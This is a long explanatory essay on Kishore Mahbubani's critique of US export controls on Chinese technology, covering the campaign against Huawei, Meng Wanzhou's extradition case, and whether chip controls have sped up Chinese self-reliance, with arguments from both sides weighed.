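# Kishore Mahbubani's case against US containment of Chinese technology and decoupling

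## Kishore Mahbubani and the dispute over restricting Chinese technology

Kishore Mahbubani (born 1948) is a Singaporean academic and former diplomat who argues that American efforts to hold back Chinese technology will fail and will harm the United States. He joined Singapore's foreign ministry in 1971, after a philosophy degree, and spent 33 years in the diplomatic service. He was ambassador to the United Nations from 1984 to 1989 and from 1998 to 2004, and presided over the Security Council in January 2001 and May 2002. From 2004 to 2017 he was dean of the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, and he is now a distinguished fellow at the university's Asia Research Institute. He set out his view of the US-China rivalry in the book *Has China Won?* (2020). In the Asia Society Policy Institute's *The United States, China, and the Future of the Global Order*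 (2024), a public debate in New York, he said that he was "not a China expert" but "a China observer", as people who live so close to China have to be.

The dispute concerns rules that the first Trump administration began and later administrations extended, with some reversals. Most are export controls, which ban the sale abroad of named goods, software or know-how, or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these controls and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled American goods without a licence. A listing applies to one company or institute, while a control on a type of chip applies to every buyer in China.

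Such rules might amount to decoupling or containment. Decoupling is the separation of the American and Chinese economies, here mainly their technology supply chains, markets and research. Containment is a policy of limiting a rival state's power by cutting its access to technology, trade or allies, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Mahbubani applies the word to US policy on China, as in *Containment of China will only lead to US being isolated* (2023), an interview with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. American officials reject that description.

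### The measures

The main steps, including the later loosening, are these:

- **December 2018:** Canadian police, acting on an American request, arrest Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.
- **May 2019:** The Commerce Department puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- **October 2022:** The department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips.
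- **August 2023:** President Biden signs an order against some American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI.
- **October 2023:** The department extends the chip controls to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits.
- **April 2025:** The second Trump administration restricts further AI chips, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) records.
- **December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China, with a 25% fee for the US government.
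- **January 2026:** A new rule replaces the presumption that such licences will fail with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- **November 2026:** A further rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and adds licence requirements for five more countries, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

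Even the tightest of these rules left much of the chip supply chain open to Chinese buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists what they could still obtain in 2025, including older chips, open-source technology, computing rented from third parties and some advanced chips under licence.

### Mahbubani's view of the rivalry

Mahbubani argues that any leading power tries to hold down its nearest rival, which is why Trump and Biden have treated China so similarly. "The number one power of the time always wants to preserve its position," he said in a May interview with Bloomberg, *China Can No Longer Be Stopped* (2026). He finds the American policy predictable but unwise, because "China can no longer be stopped". China's growth would end, he said, only if its government gave up improving its people's livelihoods.

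He had given his reasons at the New York debate, where he argued that China's rise comes from the wish of 1.4 billion people to become prosperous and that foreign forecasts of its collapse have a poor record. By his figures, Chinese output was $360 billion when *The Economist* first predicted a collapse in 1990, and it had grown fiftyfold, to $18 trillion, by the time the magazine declared the growth over. He granted that the economy has serious problems with demography and investor confidence. This is a good argument against anyone who expects sanctions to keep China poor. It is much less relevant to chips, because export controls target particular machines and processes, and a country can grow rich while lacking one of them for ten years.

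He also holds that American leaders entered the contest without deciding what they wanted from it. He credits this point to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who went to Beijing in 1971 to open relations. The two talked while he was writing the book. At the debate he suggested that the United States might want to stop China's economic growth (here he mentioned tariffs and chips), overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, or shut China off from the world as it had shut off the Soviet Union. He said each of these "can't be done".

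Mahbubani draws his advice to Americans from George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the containment of the Soviet Union. Kennan thought the outcome of the Cold War would depend on the "spiritual vitality" of the two societies. Mahbubani told Bloomberg that Kennan, if he were alive today, would urge the United States to improve the lives of the poorer half of its people before building more aircraft carriers. But Kennan recommended renewal at home alongside containment, which makes him an awkward authority for an opponent of containment.

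Mahbubani also criticizes Beijing. In the book, according to John West's review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he calls China's alienation of American business a grave strategic mistake. He lists forced transfers and theft of intellectual property, cyber intrusions, broken agreements, and the arrogance of Chinese officials after the 2008 financial crisis. American companies had defended China in Washington in earlier years, but they did not do so when Trump launched the trade war.

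After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Mahbubani made a new argument in *What will be the main long-term impact of the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), a comment for the news site NOTUS. He wrote that the "real fight on China policy" would be between Trump and "the D.C. establishment". He thinks Trump accepts a "G2 world" of two peers, while both parties in Washington still want to stop China. By November, he and Li Li were asking the US and China for "coordination and leadership, not co-hegemony" in *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026), published in The Straits Times.

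The claim about Trump is hard to reconcile with the Bloomberg interview, published one day after the NOTUS comment, in which Mahbubani said that the rivalry was "not about personalities". If one president can change the policy, the logic of geopolitics constrains it less than he suggests. Events since then also do not show a clean split between Trump and the establishment. The November 2026 rule came a week after China extended a trade truce by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, which both answer to Trump, wrote the rule.

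### The defenders' view

American officials describe a much narrower policy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the standard version in April 2023, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. He called it "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. He said the controls would be limited to "technology that could tilt the military balance", denied that they were a "technology blockade", and noted that US-China trade had set a record the year before. He described the aim as "de-risking", or reducing dangerous dependence on China, rather than decoupling.

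Sullivan based this approach on the preceding decades, when governments had expected economic integration to make China more responsible. He said integration had not stopped China from expanding its military ambitions. In October 2024 he argued that it makes no sense to let companies sell advanced technology to countries that could use it to gain a military advantage over the United States (Medill on the Hill, 2024). In the same speech he said it would be a mistake to return to the near-absence of trade between Cold War rivals.

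A week before Sullivan's 2023 speech, Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* that a full separation of the two economies would be "disastrous for both countries". She said the security measures were not meant to win a competitive economic advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization", and that the government would hold to them "even when they force trade-offs with our economic interests". So the defenders concede that the restrictions do the United States some economic harm, but they think the security justifies it.

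Mahbubani does not believe the assurances. In *America Can't Stop China's Rise*, Chan, Harburg and Mahbubani (2023) quoted both speeches and contrasted them with the Biden administration's actions. It had kept Trump's tariffs, which Biden had criticised as a candidate. It had also banned exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to follow, and restricted investment. The tariffs are the strongest evidence against the assurances, because they fall largely on goods with no military use. The investment order is weaker evidence, because the passage they quote from it limits the ban to technologies that could significantly advance Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.

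Some later defenders have been less careful than Yellen. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November 2026 rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Staying ahead is a broader aim than keeping chips out of weapons. Mahbubani therefore has a fair point about motive, though trying to keep a lead in one technology still falls far short of trying to stop a country's growth.

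### The debate with Orville Schell

Orville Schell, who directs the Asia Society's centre on US-China relations, opposed Mahbubani in the March 2024 debate. Schell accepted that China has every right to be a great power and that great powers dislike losing their place, but he objected that a rule about great powers leaves out what kind of state China is. He called it a "Marxist Leninist regime" that had changed greatly under Xi, and asked whether other countries would feel comfortable with a new "techno autocracy".

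Schell then turned to China's regional ambitions: its claims in the South China Sea, the dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands, the confrontation with the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal, the threat of a forced union with Taiwan, and the claim to the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. He said that nine American administrations had supported engagement with China and that Xi had ended it. If Schell is right, concern about the military uses of advanced chips is a practical worry rather than a pretext.

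Mahbubani replied that most states follow the UN Charter's principle of not interfering in other countries' internal affairs, so they deal with whatever government is in power. He said Americans had done the same when it suited them. They courted China in 1971, although its leader, Mao Zedong, was not a liberal, and they now cultivate Vietnam, which also has a ruling Communist Party. He denied that Xi dreams of reviving communism and said Xi wants to use the party to restore a great civilisation after a bad century. He conceded that China had been "far too assertive" in the South China Sea and that the nine-dash line, which marks its claims there, was a "huge mistake" and had no basis in international law. But he said that quarrels between neighbours are normal and that Southeast Asian countries have kept the peace with China by adjusting to it.

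Mahbubani had the stronger argument on ideology, because the American record with communist governments is as he described it, but the weaker one on ambition. Schell answered the Vietnamese example by saying that Vietnam does not seek to dominate the South China Sea and does not threaten Taiwan, and Mahbubani offered no real reply. One of Mahbubani's favourite maxims is that a "benevolent great power is an oxymoron", since all such powers pursue their own interests. This supports the other side, because a neighbour or rival who believes it has good reason to care about what China's armed forces can build.

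### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers were somewhat divided over *Has China Won?*. The most favourable review, Prospect's *Has China won?* (2020), called the book "compelling" and "a bracing corrective to western-centric views". Its reviewer still thought that Mahbubani overreached in crediting China with "antimilitary DNA", a description at odds with Mao's past as a guerrilla commander. West recommended the book but found it "riddled with questionable assertions". He complained that Mahbubani predicted the American economy would fall to second place but said little about China's debt, ageing population and weak productivity growth. He also thought the proposal to halve American military spending was highly unlikely to be adopted.

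China Books Review's *Not yet, possibly never* was hostile. Its reviewer described "a stream of provocations aimed almost exclusively at the United States" and objected that Mahbubani asked the Americans hard strategic questions but did not ask Beijing equivalent ones. The reviewer had a stake, having worked on a report about Chinese interference abroad that the book dismisses, but West made a similar charge of imbalance. Even this review concluded that Mahbubani "mustn't be ignored", because the United States needs foreign friends who will tell it to fix its own problems. In November 2026 China International Communications Group, a Chinese state publishing group, gave him an Orchid Award for cultural exchange, according to Xinhua's *Asia sees "explosion of cultural confidence," says Singaporean scholar Kishore Mahbubani* (2026).

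### Stopping, slowing and backfiring

Chan and colleagues switch freely between three claims: that the restrictions cannot stop China, that they do not slow China and may even speed it up, and that they leave America worse off. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Whether the restrictions can stop China depends on whether it eventually develops the technology, however long that takes and whatever it costs. Chan and colleagues recall that China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, after the United States restricted its access to GPS in 1999, and that it tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 after the Soviet Union had withheld the technology. Cases like these are the right kind of evidence for this question. But Sullivan and Yellen never promised to stop China, so proving Mahbubani right on this point would do little to undermine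 their policy.

Whether the restrictions slow China is a question of time and quantity, and it is much harder to answer because it requires a comparison with a China that had kept buying freely, which nobody can observe. The usable evidence is indirect: how far Chinese chips trail the best foreign ones, how many of them Chinese factories make and at what cost, and how much investment the controls prompted that would not have happened anyway. Chan and colleagues point to the Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 Huawei phone with a Chinese-made 5G chip. The phone proves that China could make such a chip by then, but it is weak evidence of whether China would have had better chips, or more of them, without the controls. Their bolder argument is that Chinese companies were content to buy American chips until the bans pushed them to become self-sufficient, which also depends on what would have happened without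 the bans.

Whether the restrictions leave America worse off depends on whether the harm from lost sales, smaller research budgets, Chinese retaliation and strained alliances outweighs the value of any military delay, which has no market price. The restrictions could be worthwhile without stopping China if the years gained mattered enough, but slowing China would not by itself make them worthwhile. The essay cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American companies $83 billion a year in revenue. That figure leaves out any military benefit and is for a stricter policy than any the United States has adopted.

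## The campaign against Huawei and the arrest of Meng Wanzhou

Huawei was the first large target of the American restrictions, so Mahbubani's predictions about it have been tested the longest. Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded the company in Shenzhen in 1987. By 2018 it was the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment. Operators were about to start building 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and the first Trump administration was urging allies to keep Huawei out of theirs.

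### Reform or destruction

In early 2019, Mahbubani wrote in *US-CHINA RELATIONS*, an article for the Financial Times, that the US government had clearly decided to go after Huawei but that he could not see a coherent strategy behind it. "Is the goal to reform and improve Huawei?" he asked. "Or to destroy it?"

Mahbubani thought other countries might support an effort to rein in Huawei. He cited the allegation that Huawei had illegally exported a sample from Akhan Semiconductor, an American company. He wrote that Huawei deserved the full penalties if it had broken the law. He also thought it might accept higher standards, because it had gone further than any other Chinese corporation in hiring Western consultancies and accountants to shape its governance. He noted Huawei's claim that its employees own it and receive the profits.

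Mahbubani accepted that the US government was right to worry about Chinese government control or manipulation of Huawei's 5G switching systems, the equipment that directs traffic through a network, but he preferred regulation to a ban. Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, had said Huawei could bid for German 5G contracts if it promised to comply with German rules. Jeremy Fleming, the head of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, had said a supplier's country of origin should not lead to an automatic ban.

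Meanwhile the American ambassador to the European Union, Gordon Sondland, pressed European countries to reject Huawei. Mahbubani thought this supported the suspicion that the United States simply wanted to destroy the company. He predicted that the attempt would fail, because Beijing would see it as an enormous loss of face and fight it "tooth and nail", and because American threats no longer stopped other countries as they once had. Huawei was also offering developing countries cheap, advanced networks with no comparable American alternative. Even if the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence network (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) all shunned Huawei, he wrote, most countries would adopt 5G networks based on Chinese technology.

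Sondland's lobbying is weak evidence of a wish to destroy Huawei, because a government that cared only about the safety of allied networks would have lobbied in the same way. Better evidence came after the article, in 2020, when the Commerce Department, which had put Huawei on the Entity List a year earlier, extended the controls to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). The two measures deprived Huawei's phones of advanced chips and Google's Android system, neither of which had much to do with the security of German switching equipment. However, a government determined to destroy the company would hardly have allowed the sales to Huawei that the department licensed, including sales of Qualcomm's chips for 4G phones. The department revoked several of those licences only in 2024.

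### The security case for exclusion

Supporters of a ban usually start with Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei says the law does not require it to build secret access into foreign networks and that it would refuse such an order. But China has no independent courts in which a company could resist one. Employee ownership would not protect Huawei either, because the law also covers private companies.

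In December 2018, the economist Jeffrey Sachs objected in *The War on Huawei* that the US government had provided no evidence of hidden surveillance capabilities in Huawei's equipment. Defenders of excluding Huawei answer that equipment that is safe on delivery can become unsafe later, because an operator keeps its network for many years and the supplier goes on updating the software. The buyer is therefore trusting both Huawei and the Chinese government to behave well in a future crisis. This argument is strong for a country that might end up in a conflict with China, but much weaker for one that expects no such conflict, or that expects the great powers to spy on it whichever supplier it chooses.

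A second worry is that if Huawei had built most of a country's network, the country would depend on the company for spare parts and updates. Beijing could threaten to withhold these during a dispute, and replacing the network would take years. But very few companies can supply a complete 5G network, so a ban also creates some dependence by leaving most operators to choose between Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland.

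Mahbubani prefers regulation, which depends on regulators being able to check the equipment. Britain had tried harder than any other country to do this. From 2010, a centre in Banbury funded by Huawei and overseen by British intelligence officials inspected the company's code. In March 2019 its oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The inspectors had found serious defects and could not confirm that the code they had examined was the same as the code running in British networks. They blamed the defects on bad engineering rather than the Chinese state, but attackers can exploit accidental flaws as easily as deliberate ones.

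Some governments hoped to limit the risk by letting Huawei supply radio equipment but keeping it out of the core, the central part of a network that handles the most sensitive functions. Australian officials rejected this idea in 2018, arguing that 5G moves sensitive functions outwards from the core, so keeping Huawei out of the core no longer offers much protection.

### Which countries excluded Huawei

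Both countries that Mahbubani cited as models later turned against Huawei. In January 2020 Britain still followed his approach, barring the company from the core and limiting it to 35% of the rest of the network. Six months later it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The American sanctions contributed heavily to this reversal. The 2020 rule cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools, and British security officials concluded that they could not vouch for equipment containing replacement chips. Mahbubani had offered regulation as an alternative to the American campaign, but the campaign made regulation much harder in Britain.

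Germany moved more slowly and required less. In July 2024 operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest by the end of 2029. They may keep much of the radio hardware.

Australia excluded Huawei from 5G in 2018, Sweden in 2020 and Canada in 2022. India left Chinese suppliers out of its 5G trials in 2021. Operators in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Brazil, among others, bought from Huawei. The government of Singapore, Mahbubani's home country, did not ban any supplier, but the main operators chose Ericsson and Nokia in 2020, and Huawei won only a smaller contract.

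Mahbubani was largely right about the developing world. He underestimated how many rich democracies outside the Five Eyes would restrict Huawei, and he was wrong to expect Britain and Germany to rely on regulation alone. His claim about "most countries" is hard to judge, because many operators buy from two or more suppliers and he did not say how much Chinese equipment would make a network "based on" Chinese technology. If the United States mainly wanted to protect its closest allies' networks, it achieved much of that goal.

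### Huawei's fall and recovery

If the US tried to destroy Huawei, it failed, but its sanctions hurt the company badly. Huawei was briefly the world's largest seller of smartphones in mid-2020. Its annual revenue fell by 29% in 2021, and Reuters' *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026) lists the loss of advanced chips and Android among the causes. Part of the fall came from the loss of Honor, the cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020 because of the sanctions.

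Huawei's revenue had recovered to 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion) by 2025, according to Ganglani, slightly below the 891 billion yuan of 2020. Five years without net growth is a poor result for a company that had been expanding quickly, but many people had expected Huawei to collapse, and by that standard it did very well.

Reuters reported that Huawei's revenue rose by 9.6% to 467.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while its net profit fell by 36% to 23.8 billion. Research and development spending rose by a quarter to 121.4 billion yuan, or 25.9% of revenue. That increase of about 24 billion yuan was larger than the fall in profit, which was about 13 billion. Huawei is spending heavily partly to replace technology that it used to buy abroad.

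Mahbubani was also right that Beijing would not let Huawei fail. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Ganglani that the sanctions had made Beijing "double down on supporting it as a national champion". Huawei has since become an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia in AI chips (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*), an outcome American officials are very unlikely to have wanted.

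### The Meng Wanzhou case

Mahbubani has written little about Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and Ren's daughter, and his 2019 article on the company does not discuss her. Her case still matters to his argument because critics of American policy often cite it as proof that Washington used its courts against a commercial rival.

Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018, while she was travelling from Hong Kong to Mexico. American prosecutors wanted her extradited for bank and wire fraud. They alleged that Huawei controlled Skycom, a company that operated in Iran, and that Meng had misled the British bank HSBC about the relationship at a meeting in Hong Kong in 2013. According to the prosecutors, her assurances led HSBC to keep Huawei as a client, and the bank's American subsidiary then cleared dollar payments that broke US sanctions.

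On 10 December China detained the Canadians Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat, and Michael Spavor, a businessman who organised trips to North Korea. It later charged both with spying. The political scientist David Zweig contrasted their treatment with Meng's in an opinion piece summarised in HKUST IEMS's *Strong but Poorly Timed, said Zweig of the US's Case against Meng*. Meng was living at home on bail and had lawyers, while the two men had no access to lawyers.

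In May 2020 a Canadian judge allowed the extradition case to continue, ruling that the alleged conduct would also be fraud under Canadian law. No court made a final decision on extradition. On 24 September 2021 Meng signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges and drop them if the defendant keeps to the terms. She flew home, and China released Kovrig and Spavor on the same day. The Associated Press reporters Sisak and Neumeister (2026) call this a prisoner swap in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*. The charges against Meng ended in 2022.

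China's conduct fits Mahbubani's prediction that it would fight hard for Huawei, but it also supports the case for excluding the company from 5G. By imprisoning two foreigners for nearly three years over the arrest of a Huawei executive, China showed that it did not treat Huawei as an ordinary private business. Other countries had reason to ask what Beijing might expect from the company in return.

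### Was the arrest lawful, and was it fair?

Sachs made the best-known argument that the prosecution was selective. He listed 25 financial institutions that had paid fines for breaking US sanctions since 2010, including HSBC, the bank Meng was accused of defrauding. JP Morgan Chase, for example, paid $88.3 million in 2011 over dealings with Cuba, Iran and Sudan. None of the institutions' chief executives or finance chiefs went to jail. Sachs said he did not object to holding executives responsible, but that the United States should start with its own.

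Sachs's comparison is weaker than it looks. He wrote that Meng was "charged with violating US sanctions on Iran", but the charge was that she had personally lied to a bank, and he accepted that governments usually arrest managers for their personal crimes. She was also not the first senior figure to be arrested in such a case. In 2017 American agents arrested Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of the Turkish state bank Halkbank, and a jury later convicted him of bank fraud and of conspiring to break the Iran sanctions. Sachs was still right that Meng's arrest was unusual, because she was more senior than Atilla.

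Transnational Litigation Blog's *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* makes a stronger argument, based on international law. Its author had made the same case in an affidavit to the Canadian court. Under customary international law, a state may regulate conduct only if it has a "genuine connection" to it. Meng was not American, the meeting took place in Hong Kong, and the bank was British. Fraud is also not a crime that any state may punish wherever it happens. The only remaining basis for jurisdiction was the meeting's effects inside the United States, which had to be substantial. The author doubted that Meng's statements had caused the dollar payments, and thought that even if they had, clearing payments between foreigners was hardly a substantial effect. He also doubted that American fraud law covered her conduct, because she had done nothing in the United States.

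Defenders of the arrest saw it as ordinary law enforcement. Lawfare's *The Detention of Huawei's CFO is Legally Justified* criticised Washington for failing to make this argument. Meng later supported the prosecutors' account of the facts by admitting in the 2021 agreement that her statements to HSBC were untrue, though she did not admit that they had broken American law. But because she never stood trial, no American court decided whether the United States had any right to prosecute her.

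Trump did the most damage to the rule-of-law defence. Ten days after the arrest, he said he would intervene in the case if that would help him get a trade deal with China. Zweig thought the legal grounds were legitimate but the timing made the arrest look political. *The Huawei Arrest* (2018) used the term "foreign affairs prosecutions" for criminal cases like this one, in which prosecutors' decisions affect foreign policy. The evidence against Meng was good, but once the president had offered to intervene for a trade deal, other countries had little reason to regard her case as a purely legal matter.

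### The conviction of Huawei

The case against the company continued without her. On 24 November 2026, after a three-month trial in Brooklyn, a jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of crimes including bank fraud, violating sanctions on Iran, money laundering and conspiring to steal trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). Two of the subsidiaries are American, so the objection that the United States had no connection to the conduct is much weaker than in Meng's case.

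The jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts. It acquitted the company of conspiring to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge prosecutors had used to portray the whole company as a criminal enterprise. Huawei's lawyers had argued that prosecutors were turning isolated wrongdoing by a few of its more than 200,000 employees into a grand conspiracy. They said the company had disciplined offenders and paid billions of dollars in licence fees, three-quarters of which went to American companies. Huawei plans to appeal. The court will sentence it in September 2027, and Sisak and Neumeister report that the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

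By the standard Mahbubani set in 2019, Huawei now deserves punishment unless its appeal succeeds. The acquittal on racketeering fits his view that the company was worth reforming. The verdict does not settle the argument about 5G, though, because prosecutors did not charge Huawei with spying on customers through their networks, which is a different offense from stealing from competitors or lying to banks.

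## Whether chip export controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

The sanctions on Huawei cut it off from advanced chips, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department extended that restriction to every buyer in China. These controls are the main test of Mahbubani's claim that American restrictions speed up China's self-reliance, its ability to design and make the technology it needs without foreign suppliers.

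### What the controls restrict

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together, so what a developer can build depends on the total processing power of the chips it can use. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Officials expected this to leave Chinese buyers with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Nvidia instead slowed the connections on its best chips without reducing their processing power. It modified the A100 by blowing fuses built into the chip. Officials had seen the problem by December 2022, but the Commerce Department did not close the gap until October 2023. In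 the twelve months between the two sets of rules, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China, though some of them were not for AI.

Other rules cover the machines that make chips. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and export controls have always kept it from shipping one to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, many of which they bought before Dutch restrictions began in 2023. American companies supply many of the tools for etching, coating and inspecting silicon, and CSIS found that a shortage of these tools had held back China's advanced output more than any lack of lithography machines.

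The controls also require American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants within days of the 2022 announcement. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A month later it tightened the rules for foreign manufacturers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, that make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

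The export controls both help and hinder Chinese self-reliance. A ban on selling chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on quality, much as a tariff would. The limits on machines and expertise make it harder for them to supply those customers. The controls could therefore raise Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market while leaving China with fewer and worse chips than it would otherwise have had.

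### The argument that the controls backfire

Chan and colleagues argued in September 2023 that US export controls had come too late. Besides the navigation and nuclear cases, they cited the Clinton administration's attempt in 1993 to restrict China's access to satellite technology. Thirty years later, China had 541 satellites and was launching a competitor to Starlink. They inferred that when China is denied a technology, it builds its own version.

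They argue that the bans on parts for Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms manufacturer, ended China's contentment with American chips. They write that America, by acting so early, "handed China its war plan years ahead of the battle". The ZTE ban of April 2018 halted most of the company's business within weeks, and Trump lifted it only in July. Any Chinese company that relied on American parts could see that it faced the same danger.

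Lost sales would also hurt American research. The essay cites US Chamber of Commerce figures showing that Chinese companies bought $70.5 billion of chips from American firms in 2019, about 37% of those firms' global sales. The Chamber expected a complete ban to reduce the firms' research spending by at least $12 billion a year and eliminate 124,000 jobs, in addition to the $83 billion a year in lost revenue. Chan and colleagues thought no other market could replace China. They also expected other chip-producing countries to break with the US and sell to China, which would make the American losses pointless. They saw Huawei's Mate 60 Pro as a sign that these effects had begun.

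### How long earlier substitutes took

The Soviet Union broke its promise to give China a sample atomic bomb in 1959, and China tested its own five years later. But Soviet engineers had already spent years helping China build a nuclear industry, so the case shows what China could do after substantial foreign help. China approved the BeiDou navigation project in 1994, five years before the American restriction that the essay treats as its cause, and completed the global system only in 2020. Chinese users could rely on the free civilian GPS signal in the meantime. China had already launched its first satellite in 1970. These cases are good evidence that China usually develops the technology it is denied, but poor evidence that the denial speeds up the work.

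Chips also differ from bombs and navigation systems, which a country can build to a fixed standard while ignoring the cost. A chipmaker has to make millions of units at a tolerable price while its rivals keep improving. Jet engines are a closer comparison, and China has struggled with them. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a Franco-American company. In chipmaking, the largest gap is EUV lithography. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, think Chinese efforts to build advanced lithography machines probably won't succeed until after 2030. The essay predicted that the Dutch government would break with the US over EUV, but it has not done so.

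Both sides quote heads of ASML. Chan and colleagues cite Peter Wennink, who said that China leads in the uses of older types of chip, such as telecoms networks and batteries. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. The two remarks are compatible because the chips Wennink described do not need EUV.

The Mate 60 Pro is weaker evidence about the 2022 controls than the essay suggests. Its chip came from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which had been running a 7-nanometre production line since July 2021, more than a year before those controls. (A smaller nanometre number means a denser and usually better chip, and TSMC had reached 7 in 2018.) The phone showed that Huawei could survive the loss of TSMC, which was an achievement, but SMIC used imported machines, and China could not yet make such a chip with its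 own equipment.

### What Beijing had already planned

Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips well before the ZTE ban. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and released its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, a year later. According to Chris Miller's history of the industry, *Chip War* (2022), the plan aimed to cut the imported share of China's chips from 85% in 2015 to 30% by 2025.

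Many Chinese companies were content, however. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Years of official encouragement had barely reduced that share. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, many technology companies first grasped how suddenly they could lose a supplier when Huawei was added to the US Entity List in May 2019 (*DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量*, 2026). State funding also grew. The national fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in October 2019, five months after the listing, and 344 billion in May 2024. On this evidence, the essay is wrong to say that "China" was content, but probably right that the bans persuaded companies to follow a policy they had mostly ignored.

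Huawei's AI chips are harder to reconcile with the essay's argument. In 2020 TSMC was about to make a 7-nanometre AI chip for the company. Huawei expected plenty of customers, because the Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state companies to drop foreign technology within three years. Then the Commerce Department's rule that year cut Huawei off from TSMC. CSIS concludes that Nvidia got the business and that the restriction set back China's attempt to do without American AI chips.

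### Delay as the aim

Defenders of the controls say the purpose is to delay China's progress. Allen writes that the controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". He thinks a temporary lead is still valuable because each generation of AI models needs far more computing power than the last, so a shortage of chips should hurt China more over time.

The debate often focuses on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 it released R1, a model broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. The legal scholar Angela Zhang went further, arguing that US limits on China's access to chips had spurred Chinese companies to use them more efficiently.

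CSIS answers that American companies were also pursuing efficiency and could apply DeepSeek's published methods to many more chips. DeepSeek had also trained V3, the model released just before R1, on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2022 limits. Its success is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in those first rules than of how the corrected rules perform.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, agrees with defenders of the controls about their effect. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said much the same to investors in May 2026, in a talk that leaked two months later. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, DeepSeek had computing equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Liang said the company was 12 to 18 months behind the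 Americans and had a twentieth of their computing. DeepSeek did not comment, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in the company confirmed the transcript.

A lag of 12 to 18 months is two or three times the roughly six months that separated R1 from its American equivalents. The two figures come from different people and may measure different things, so they do not prove that the gap has grown, but they make it hard to believe that the shortage has been good for DeepSeek.

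Liang was more optimistic about Chinese chips. He told the investors that the chips' software was no longer a problem and that the bottleneck was manufacturing capacity.

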